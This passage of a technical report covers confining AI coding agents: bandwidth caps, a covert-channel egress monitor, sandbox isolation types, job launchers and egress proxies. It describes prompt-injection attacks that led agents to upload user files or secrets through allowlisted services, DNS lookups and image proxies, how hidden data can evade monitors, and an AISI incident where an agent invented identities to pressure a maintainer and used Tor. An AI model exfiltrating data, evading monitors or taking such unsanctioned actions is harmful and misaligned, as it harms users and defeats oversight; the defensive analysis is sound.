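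Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for withstanding the most capable state attackers. They would put every system with direct access to protected weights inside an isolated enclave with a physical limit on its outbound bandwidth. Transfers too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. AI models that run research experiments would work outside the enclaves, in confined environments on a wider network that also has no external connections. A coding agent there could not fetch a missing package from a public registry. Someone would have to import it, and the draft requires screening and human review for all external data.

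An ordinary company can cap its agent's traffic too, but the cap must leave room for the agent's work. Each request to the model carries the conversation so far, so if a task takes 200 requests averaging 400 kilobytes, the agent sends 80 megabytes to the provider. A cap of 100 megabytes per task would still be enough to let out a 50-megabyte repository, while a 10-gigabyte archive would take at least 100 tasks. Separate caps for each destination would be tighter, since the code host may need to receive only about a megabyte.

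### Data hidden in ordinary output

A limit on how much data an agent can send does little to stop a small secret hidden in a normal-looking message to an approved destination. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's outgoing messages and is meant to destroy anything hidden in them. Metere assumes that the attacker controls what the agent sends and when, and knows how the monitor works but does not control it.

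Text passes through a series of stages. Some delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, and put structured data in a standard order. Stronger stages standardize spacing and punctuation and replace synonyms with one fixed word. Others limit how often messages leave, or release them at regular intervals so that their timing carries no information.

The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. It subtracts bits for any random-looking data in a message, and the budget refills at a set rate. Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, holds up to 6 bits per character, so a 1,000-character block uses 6,000 bits of the budget. At one bit per second, that amount would take 100 minutes to refill. Once the budget runs out, the monitor can delay or block further suspicious messages.

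Images and sound need a different approach because, in Metere's view, no classifier can reliably distinguish genuine media from data in disguise. The monitor accepts files with a valid signature from an approved producer, such as a charting tool, and alters all others to damage any hidden content.

Metere tested the text stages against working encoders, with 20 trials for each type of channel. By default, the monitor enforces only a block on recognizable credentials and those rewrites that leave the visible text unchanged. These settings completely closed five channels, which used invisible characters, look-alike letters and similar tricks. Four others, based on spacing, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks, stayed fully open, although the monitor flagged every attempt. When every stage was enforced, all nine closed, and so did a timing channel. Rounding the send times left about a fifth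 of the timing channel open, and release at fixed intervals closed it. Metere gives an average reduction of 60.2% for the default settings across eleven channels, but the results list only ten, and the nine with a default figure average about 56%.

Metere's method for measuring leakage is useful beyond this design. It estimates the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits received, which is how much one reveals about the other, and corrects for the small sample, so it can give exactly zero for a closed channel. The more obvious method, applying C = 1 − H(p) to the receiver's error rate, would usually show some capacity even for a closed channel, because a receiver who is only guessing will rarely score exactly 50% in a short test. A score of 51.6%, for example, would give a capacity of about 0.0007 bits per use.

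A score of zero applies only to the encoders tested. Metere wrote both the encoders and the defence, and works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor. Every trial contained hidden data, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how often the monitor would flag harmless messages. One of the fifteen text, image and sound encoders survived, by hiding data in the overall brightness of images. The monitor can limit this channel, by default to 3 bits per image, but can't remove it without spoiling the pictures. Metere also accepts that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

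Source code is harder to clean than chat messages. Changing the spacing can break a Python program, and renaming a function can break every file that calls it. Metere warns that strict enforcement may rewrite or block legitimate material, including long sections of code. The text stages also process only messages, so a company would need a separate checkpoint for pushed branches. A budget based on random-looking data would not catch a secret spread across ordinary choices of names and structure.

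A company that wanted a firm upper bound on leaked data could limit the compressed size of each fix, since a fix cannot hold more hidden bits than its compressed size. But a modest fix might compress to 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits, which is more than sixty times the length of a 256-bit key. If the agent has read such a key, a size limit that allows the fix cannot rule out that the fix contains the key.

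## How well can the machine that runs the agent be isolated?

Limits on what an agent can send work only if the agent can't escape the sandbox that enforces them. How hard it is to escape depends largely on what the sandbox shares with its host, the computer it runs on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. The kernel is part of what Lampson called the supervisor, which the customer has to trust.

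### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

In an operating-system sandbox, the host's kernel blocks some of a program's requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Bubblewrap, also on Linux, uses namespaces to give a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network connections, so the program can't open a folder that is missing from its view.

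Containers use many of the same Linux features, and package a program with the files it needs so it runs the same way on any machine. The program still makes its requests directly to the host's kernel. The shayon.dev blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* points out that containers on one host therefore share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory management. A flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet affects all the containers on that host.

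gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed software and the host. It answers most system calls itself, so the software can reach much less of the real kernel. Wang and Zheng note that this slows system calls and causes compatibility problems for some build tools.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and its boundary is enforced by a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among virtual ones. A microVM is a small virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel, built to start quickly. According to the University of Cambridge's guidance for developers, a flaw in the shared kernel can be enough to escape from a container, but code in a microVM would also have to break through hardware-enforced virtualization. Virtual machines still share the processor and memory, so they do not close timing channels.

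| Type | Main thing shared with the host | Approximate start-up time | Where coding products use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The whole kernel, minus blocked requests | 6–30 milliseconds | Claude Code and Codex on a developer's machine |
| Container | The whole kernel, minus blocked requests | 300 milliseconds | Anthropic's example development container for Claude Code |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | 200 milliseconds | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product |
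| Virtual machine | The hardware and hypervisor | 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a microVM | Docker Sandboxes, Claude Cowork, Claude Code's cloud sessions |

The times come from Wang and Zheng, and a full virtual machine takes longer to start than a microVM.

Products that use the same type of sandbox can have very different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex applies its local sandbox automatically, using Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux and its own system on Windows. These mechanisms change quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in November 2025. Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but Anthropic leaves the sandbox off until the user or an administrator turns it on, and offers none for native Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless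 it has been configured to quit.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says this sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work, and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the same sandbox.

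Containers are a doubtful choice for confining a capable agent that is trying to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest model tested could escape at least once from every container in a benchmark where known weaknesses had been planted deliberately. This doesn't show that the model could escape from a patched and carefully configured container, but a company relying on containers would have to keep every one in that condition. The paper cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine.

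### Why files and network have to be isolated together

Suppose the company in the training-test example restricts which files the agent can read but not its network access. The agent can't read the engineer's private keys, but it needs to read the repository to do its job, and it can send what it reads anywhere.

Suppose the company restricts the agent's network access but lets it write to any file. The agent could change a program or startup script that later runs outside the sandbox. When the engineer next opens a terminal, the altered script would run with the engineer's normal network access and could send data out, even though the network limit had worked on every command the agent ran.

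Claude Code's defaults depend on combining file isolation with a network limit. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Unless the user adds a rule against reading those files, the network limit is the main thing keeping the credentials on the machine. Even inside the project folder, the sandbox blocks changes to files that could run code later, such as Git hooks and Claude Code's own settings. A user can turn off file isolation and keep the network limit, but a repository's settings can't, because the agent or an attacker may have written them.

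### A light sandbox for single commands

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock is a sandbox for a developer's Linux machine, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. It needs no administrator rights. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that the company can set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor program outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on what happens at run time.

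The supervisor can withdraw permissions during a task, such as network access once installation ends. A classic weakness of checking a program's requests is that the program can ask to contact an approved address, then swap in another after the check. Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so a later change has no effect.

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data with no network access and pass its output to a second stage that has network access but can't open the original files. Wang and Zheng caution that a hijacked first stage could still control what it passes on. The developer also has to find a sensible way to divide the work.

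On a laptop-class processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, while starting a Docker container took about 44 times as long as starting a command under Sandlock. If an agent ran 200 commands, each in a fresh sandbox, start-up would take about one second in total with Sandlock and 53 seconds with Docker. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of that difference. The database Redis ran at normal speed under Sandlock but at only about 76% of that speed in Docker. A short exchange over a connection that the supervisor handles takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible delay compared with a call to a model.

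These results apply to a narrow threat model. Wang and Zheng assume that an attacker may control the code or data inside the sandbox, but they trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the scaffold. They exclude kernel flaws, side channels (information that leaks through effects such as timing) and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. All ten of their effectiveness checks passed, but these checks covered simple cases, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and didn't include attempts by a skilled attacker. They still recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

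### What passes through a virtual machine's boundary

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) assumes, more pessimistically, that the agent is an adversary with full control inside the sandbox, whatever the cause. SideKernel runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. The design has to protect the host from the agent and keep the agent from sending out the data it holds or attacking other systems. A credential broker on the host supplies the agent's login, and a switch can block all network traffic except calls to Anthropic's API. The user must approve turning the switch off.

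For convenience, SideKernel automatically gives the agent write access to the current folder, so the agent can destroy anything there. It also makes any network port that the agent opens available on the host, which Prasakis acknowledges could expose the user to a malicious service. The user can't yet block all sites except a chosen list, and SideKernel keeps no log of the agent's activity or the sites it contacts. Nobody has formally reviewed its security, and Prasakis reports no measurements of its speed.

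Prasakis made these choices after an informal survey in which 26 of 68 coding-agent users said they currently used a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. A third of those surveyed worked in security, so use among developers generally may be lower. But seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some people counted as having no sandbox probably had one. In a comparison of 23 features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and three rivals had 12. Prasakis wrote and ran the tests, which check for convenience features and don't measure security.

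Docker Sandboxes puts a strong boundary around the agent but can let its file edits reach the host by design. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a microVM with its own kernel, in which the agent can take full administrative control. But if the user shares a folder in the usual way, the agent's edits appear on the host immediately. They can include build files and Git hooks that will run on the host when the developer next builds or commits. Docker tells users to treat such files like a contribution from an untrusted stranger.

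Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent can read the host's repository but makes its changes in a private copy. The developer then chooses which changes to bring back. This protects the original from changes, but the agent can still read every file in the folder, including Git-ignored files that contain passwords. By default, programs in the sandbox can also sign requests through the developer's SSH agent, a program on the host that holds login keys. As with a credential broker, the coding agent can use the keys without holding them.

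The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine. No component outside it could grant an exception, unlike in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond at all, so Anthropic moved the scaffold onto the host. Only the code that Claude runs stayed in the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits that code, but a flaw in the scaffold could now expose the host.

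The scaffold deserves attention because Anthropic reports that hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have held up across its products, while the newer components it built itself have not. In three cases reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, Claude Code acted on settings in a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A malicious project could therefore run code before any safeguard that depended on the user's answer took effect. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading the settings. These are only the flaws that people found and reported, so they don't show that the older components have none.

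### The loss of visibility

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why theirs couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. Cowork runs Claude in a virtual machine to isolate it from the host, which also prevents the host's security software from monitoring Claude. The whole virtual machine shows up as a single opaque process.

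Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. According to its support page, Cowork sessions in the cloud run entirely outside the customer's computers, so monitoring software on those computers can't observe them either. A company could recover some visibility by recording traffic at a proxy outside the virtual machine, where the agent can't alter the record. That would show which sites the agent contacted, but not which files it read or which programs it ran.

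### Graphics processors and remote machines

The training test needs a GPU, which makes strong isolation harder on a developer's own machine. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a personal setup that uses a virtual machine for most work and a container for work that needs the GPU. Winninger considers the container weaker, but both the user and the agent needed the GPU, and Winninger found that passing it through to a virtual machine was too much trouble in that case. The laptop's GPU also lacks the features that allow data-centre GPUs to be divided among several virtual machines. gVisor's GPU support is experimental and lags behind new drivers. Winninger accepts that the container won't confine an attack on the GPU driver, which runs in the host's kernel.

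Renting a virtual machine with a GPU avoids this compromise, because the driver runs in the rented machine's own kernel. But the company then has to control what the rented machine can do and who can start one.

Cloud providers let customers attach an identity to a machine so that programs on it can use other cloud services without a stored password. Amazon calls this identity a role, Google a service account and Microsoft a managed identity. Usually, any program on the machine can get temporary credentials for the identity by requesting them from a metadata service at a fixed local address. This is ambient authority, permission that a program has because of where it runs. If the identity can read every dataset in the company, so can the training test and every package it installs.

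One remedy is to block the metadata service. The proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox refuses to connect to an approved hostname that resolves only to a local address, such as the metadata service's. The check applies to hostnames, so administrators should also keep the service's numeric address off the allowlist. Winninger's firewall blocks the agent's traffic to the entire address range that includes the service. The company has to block the service on the remote machine too.

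If the job needs cloud access, for instance to fetch training data, the company can attach an identity to the machine whose only permission is to read that dataset. Temporary credentials are a weaker safeguard. They limit how long a stolen copy works, but a program still running on the machine can request new ones.

### Why the right to start a machine matters

Starting a machine is a call in Lampson's sense, so under transitivity the company has to trust or confine whatever runs there. Let D(P) be the places to which a program P can send data directly. If P can start other programs Q₁, Q₂ and so on with code it has chosen, then the places that P's data can reach are

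R(P) = D(P) ∪ R(Q₁) ∪ R(Q₂) ∪ …

where ∪ means that the sets are combined. Suppose the agent's own sandbox can contact only the code host, but the agent can start a machine with open internet access. Then R(Q₁) is the whole internet, and so is R(P). The agent can put the repository into the job's files and have the job send it. An agent that can start an unconfined machine is therefore unconfined itself, however strong its own sandbox is.

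If the agent can choose a new machine's identity, it can use every permission of any identity it is allowed to attach. A job on that machine may also keep running after the agent's session ends, so closing the sandbox may not stop it.

On a single computer, the operating system can apply a sandbox's limits to every program started inside it. OpenAI says that any program a Codex command starts stays within the same boundary as the command. But the limits don't carry over when the agent can ask a more powerful program outside the sandbox to start something for it. Docker's engine, which starts containers, is a common example. Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed command access to the host's engine effectively gives it access to the host. Docker Sandboxes solves this by running a separate engine inside each microVM, so any container the agent starts stays inside the microVM.

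A cloud machine does not inherit the agent's limits. The request that creates it and the cloud account's rules determine its network access, identity and storage, so the company has to make both at least as strict as those limits.

### Controlling what a job can do

A fixed job template does this by leaving the agent very little to choose. The agent sends a request to a launcher, a small service outside the sandbox that alone has permission to start machines. The launcher fills in everything else. For the training test, the division might look like this:

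| Part of the request | Risk if the agent chooses it | Value in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Code | It may do anything the machine allows | The agent's branch |
| Network | The job can send data to sites the sandbox blocks | None, except a route for returning results |
| Identity | The agent gains that identity's permissions | Can read one test dataset |
| Storage | The job can read or alter other jobs' files | A new disk, erased afterwards |
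| Size and duration | The agent can run up a large bill | One GPU for ten minutes, one job at a time |

The agent still chooses the code, because the job exists to test that code. The template therefore has to be safe for any code, and the company shouldn't rely on the launcher to recognize bad code. The template also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. If the launcher read the template from the agent's branch, the agent could give itself network access in the same change as the bug fix.

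Running these jobs in a separate cloud account limits the damage if the template is too permissive, because a badly configured job can reach much less when the account has no production data and no permission to access accounts that do. OpenAI similarly advises developers to use separate environments for workloads that must not share data, and to run those workloads in isolated compute such as virtual machines. (A later section covers OpenAI's own move to virtual machines.) A separate account can also have its own spending limit, which would help contain the cost if an agent started forty jobs instead of one.

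Each job can also have its own identity, which expires when the job ends. Similarly, Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for a single session, and Anthropic can revoke the token without logging the user out. NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox also gives each workload its own identity, according to Winninger. Separate identities make it easier to trace an action to one job and cut that job off, whereas revoking a shared identity would stop every job that uses it.

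Finally, the company can set rules above the level where the agent or its job operates. On Amazon's cloud, administrators grant permission to attach an identity to a machine separately from permission to start one, and can restrict it to named identities. They can also cap the permissions of an entire account, and nobody working inside that account can raise the cap. Claude Code has a local equivalent. When an administrator requires the sandbox, the program ignores any settings in a repository that would loosen it. Developers can still loosen some of the rules in their own settings unless the administrator locks those too.

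The launcher holds the authority that the company took away from the agent, so the company has to trust it in Lampson's sense. A flaw in how the launcher checks requests could let the agent start an unconfined machine, which the template was meant to prevent. Anthropic's experience with its own components suggests that a company should review a custom launcher at least as carefully as the virtual machines it starts.

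## How do data leave through destinations the agent is allowed to use?

A GPU job can run with no network access, but the agent that requests it has to reach the model, the code host and the package mirror. Most products route these connections through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic to approved destinations and blocks the rest. Data can still leave when the proxy works as designed, because outsiders often have accounts on the approved sites.

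### What the proxy checks

Claude Code's local sandbox is a typical example. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no direct connection to the network. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. When the agent runs a package installer, the connection is made in four steps:

1. The installer asks the proxy to connect it to a host, such as a package registry.
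2. The proxy compares the host name with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
3. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the site's numeric address and connects to it.
4. The installer and the registry set up encryption, and the proxy passes the encrypted data between them.

The proxy can therefore record the host name, the time and the amount of data, but not which function of the site the program used, which account it used, or what it sent. If the agent sends 40 kilobytes to the code host, those records don't show whether the data went to the company's repository or to a stranger's.

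Even the host name may be misleading, because the program supplies it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might use domain fronting, in which a program names an approved site to the proxy but requests a different one inside the encrypted connection.

A proxy can close this gap by decrypting the traffic. It poses as the destination, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate, and some don't. Claude Code has an experimental decryption option, but it is meant for inserting credentials and doesn't filter content. Anthropic advises companies that need stronger guarantees to run their own inspecting proxy. Claude Code's domain lists and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent through that proxy, so the company has to rebuild those checks itself.

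Any proxy also causes compatibility problems. Most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an approved host. In a forum thread, *Codex internet access not working*, a developer reports that tests couldn't reach an outside service, and another user replies that the test program must be configured to use the proxy. Anthropic handles tools that can't use a proxy by running them outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. A strict network rule can therefore lead users to exempt some commands from all of the sandbox's restrictions.

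The proxy can also have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. If a policy listed no allowed domains, the software didn't properly enforce the network limit, so a user who approved no sites could have had less protection than one who approved a single site. Anthropic has fixed the bug, but a company should still check that a forbidden connection fails.

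### How much a broad entry opens

Most users start from a list that the vendor wrote. Docker warns that the default list for its sandboxes includes broad wildcards, such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover many services besides the AI interfaces that agents need. It advises users to review the active rules and remove those they don't need. Docker's *Policies* also warns that approving `github.com` gives access to everything on the site, including content that any user can post.

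OpenAI offers a preset of about 70 domains for Codex cloud tasks, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. It says finding the right domains for a project may take trial and error, which makes presets attractive. GitHub reduces the guesswork for Copilot by adding a warning to the pull request when its firewall blocks something, with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

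The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In Copilot's firewall, approving a domain also approves every subdomain, while in Docker's local sandboxes an entry without a wildcard covers only the exact name. A company that copied its Docker list into Copilot's settings would permit more than before. The "deny-all" label in Docker's cloud sandboxes can also mislead, because that default still permits destinations that rules for the particular sandbox or agent kit allow.

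An allowlist of exact host names is much better than one with wildcards, but data can still leave through a host on the list. That host can even be a package mirror that the company runs itself, as the next section describes.

### The Cowork files case

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine behind an allowlist of network destinations. The list included Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs in order to use Claude. The same API lets customers store files, and the key sent with each request determines whose account receives the file. Outsiders can have accounts and keys too, so a request sent with an outsider's key would upload the file to that outsider's account.

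Security researcher Johann Rehberger found this weakness before Cowork existed, in claude.ai's code execution feature. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how hidden instructions in a document could lead Claude to upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list of allowed destinations was Anthropic's API.

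Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report about an hour later as out of scope, treating it as a matter of model safety. Five days later it said the report was in scope and closing it had been a process error. Rehberger suggested fixing the problem by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Cowork launched in January 2026 with the same weakness. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). A document with hidden instructions led Cowork to upload a loan estimate, which included partial Social Security numbers, from the user's folder to an outsider's account. The user never had to approve anything. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but the attack also worked against Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor describes as more resistant to prompt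 injection. Both researchers used test data, and neither reported a theft from a real user.

In Anthropic's account, the sandbox worked perfectly. The proxy found the destination on the list of allowed destinations and let the files through. Reviewing the logs might not have revealed the theft, because a hijacked agent's upload is recorded as a successful, authorized call. A credential broker, which keeps the user's keys away from the agent, wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the attacker supplied the key.

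The API also failed Lampson's test of trust, which requires that a service not help a confined program leak data. A company that uses Cowork already trusts Anthropic to receive its files, but a confined program can still leak them through a storage service that outsiders also use.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects an outsider's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's program.

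A program that took complete control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a proxy inside it. Anthropic enforces two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so those two would survive such a takeover. The repair also covers only one host, and Rehberger warned that other sites on the approved list might allow similar leaks.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, whereas it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Approving a domain gives the agent every function reachable there, so for the training-test repair, the company should ask who else can store or read data at each site, as well as who runs it. For example, approving a cloud provider's storage domain may approve the storage of every customer of that provider.

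### Name lookups and images

A command that looks like a harmless read can send data out. Before version 1.0.4, Claude Code ran certain commands without asking the user because Anthropic had classed them as safe. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* showed that injected instructions could make the agent use those commands to send out secrets, such as API keys, in DNS lookups.

A name lookup is a computer's request for a site's numeric address. The request can reach a name server run by the domain's owner, so the name itself can carry data even if the computer never connects to the site. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands. Anthropic fixed it in June 2025 and forced users of old versions to update. The list named commands instead of destinations, but the mistake resembles the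 one in Cowork because in both cases the approved items could do more than the people who approved them intended.

Sandboxes handle DNS lookups differently. Vercel's strictest setting blocks them along with all other outbound traffic. E2B automatically permits a public DNS server when a customer filters by domain, though the customer can turn this off. In Claude Code's current sandbox, the proxy looks up a name only after checking it against the allowlist and finding it permitted.

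Displaying an image can leak data for a similar reason, because the program has to request the image from a server. GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub's website, used to show images in its answers. GitHub restricted where the images could come from but allowed those delivered by its own image service, which fetches pictures from outside sites. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how hidden instructions could make Copilot send private source code and secrets out through that service. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that the leaked material included Amazon cloud keys and details of unfixed security flaws. GitHub fixed the problem by turning off images in Copilot Chat, which was simple and reliable but removed the feature for every user.

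Tools that fetch web pages need their own limits. Claude Code's web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox, so the list of domains that shell commands can reach doesn't restrict it. An administrator has to set separate permission rules for it.

### Harm that goes out by permitted access

An agent can also do harm through permitted access without leaking anything. In July 2026, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project from inside its virtual machine. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

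AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

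In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent had apparently chosen the project in the mistaken belief that it was connected to the task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

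Nine of the 43 runs (about 21%) involved misconduct, but this shouldn't be read as the model's normal rate. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misconduct, since agents also acted this way in runs with correct instructions. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

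Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, but not by the outcome, given that the filters were off too. AISI's security team discovered the incident because it noticed the agent's traffic to the anonymity network Tor. An allowlist would have stopped that traffic and the agent's use of an online file-transfer service, since a coding task normally needs neither. But an allowlist based only on host names could still have let the agent propose its change on GitHub, which many default allowlists include. To stop that, AISI would have had to limit what the agent could do on GitHub.

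AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests, as it had already done in its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

### Access for part of the task

The simplest way to narrow network access is to turn it off after setup, as Codex cloud tasks do by default. Modal's *Networking and security* describes a more gradual approach for rented sandboxes, where a customer can allow broad access during installation and then restrict it to the few domains a tool needs.

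An agent without internet access can't look up current documentation or run tests that call an outside service. The setup phase also needs protection. In Codex cloud tasks, secrets are available only during setup, when third-party packages are installed over an open network. A malicious package could read the secrets before they are removed, so the company still has to control what setup installs. It should also review any change the agent makes to the dependency list before another session installs from it.

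In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. The agent lists the extra hosts that a command needs, and if the reviewing model approves, only that command can reach them, and only while it runs. The user does not have to predict every host, but access depends on a model's judgment. An administrator who wants a binding control can lock the allowlist, and Claude Code will then refuse requests for extra hosts.

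### Limits by method, path and account

A proxy that can read web requests can apply more precise rules, such as limiting which methods they use. The main methods are GET, which retrieves something, and POST, which submits something. Codex cloud tasks can be limited to GET and two other methods meant only for reading. Codex on a developer's machine has a similar "limited" mode. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that this mode also disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose relay, because the proxy can't tell whether the encrypted traffic inside it is read-only.

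Limits on HTTP methods are good at preventing an agent from publishing things. They would let it download most tools but not open a pull request through GitHub's website or API. They are much weaker at protecting secrets, because a GET request still sends the address being requested, and an address can easily hold a 256-bit key. The company would also have to make exceptions for legitimate work that uses POST, such as calling the model or downloading a repository with Git over HTTPS, even though the download only reads data.

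Rules can also name a path, the part of a web address after the host name. GitHub lets administrators restrict Copilot to one project's folder on a package server. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a separate tool for confining agents, has to decrypt traffic to filter it by path.

Applied to the Cowork leak, these rules would have had quite different effects.

| What the rule limits | Does the proxy have to decrypt? | Effect on the upload | Main cost |
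|---|---|---|---|
| Host name | No | None | Some tools can't use a proxy |
| Method | Yes | Blocks it, but also blocks calls to the model | Exceptions for ordinary work |
| Path | Yes | Blocks it if file storage is not on the list | Someone has to find and maintain every path the product needs |
| Account | Yes | Blocks it, because the key belongs to an outsider | A separate check for each service's keys or tokens |

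The account rule fits the Cowork leak best, because it blocks the outsider's account without removing a function the user may need. It requires the company to know how each service identifies accounts, though, which is practical for a model provider and a code host but not for 70 domains. Decryption also has a drawback, because it makes everything the agent sends readable at the proxy.

### Splitting the task

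Another approach is to divide the work so that the part of the agent exposed to hostile text can't send anything out directly. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents inside GitHub's build service, do this for changes to GitHub. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to misuse its legitimate channels, for instance by encoding a secret in a public comment.

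The agent can read issues and code, but anything it tries to publish goes into a buffer. After the agent finishes, ordinary software checks that the workflow permits each kind of change and that the changes stay within a set limit, such as three pull requests. The software also removes any secrets it detects and can strip out web addresses. Separate jobs then make the approved changes, using permissions the agent lacks.

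Because nothing is published until the agent has finished, it can't open a pull request, watch the automated build fail and correct its fix in the same run. Removing web addresses also removes useful links. The checks can reliably limit the number and type of changes, but they can't detect a secret spread across ordinary choices of wording. They also don't guarantee that a person will look at the result. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically.

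GitHub's agent still has filtered internet access while it reads. A stricter split would remove that access from any stage that reads untrusted text. Anthropic describes a related pattern in which a subordinate agent reads the text and gives the main agent structured facts instead of the text.

Suppose outsiders have discussed the failing training test in a public issue. A reading stage could study the discussion with no network connection apart from the scaffold's calls to the model. It would then fill in three fields, such as the affected component, the type of error and the library version, each from a list of 16 options. A second stage, with network access, would receive only those answers. Each field carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the reading stage can pass on at most 12 bits. This is far too little for a key or a new set of instructions, but a hijacked reading stage could still misdirect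 the repair.

Such a short form leaves out what is often the most useful part of a bug report, an exact error message or an unexpected explanation. Adding a free-text field would preserve that detail but also let injected instructions through. Anthropic also warns that the main agent may trust a subordinate's report more than it would trust the original text, because the report seems to come from its own side.

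The training-test repair is also hard to divide cleanly. The second stage has to install third-party packages, and their documentation and error messages are untrusted text too. The company could install the packages and then cut off the network before any model reads their contents. But if the agent then needed another version of the library, it would have to ask for a new installation and start the stage again.

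## How did a shared package mirror become a message board and a way out?

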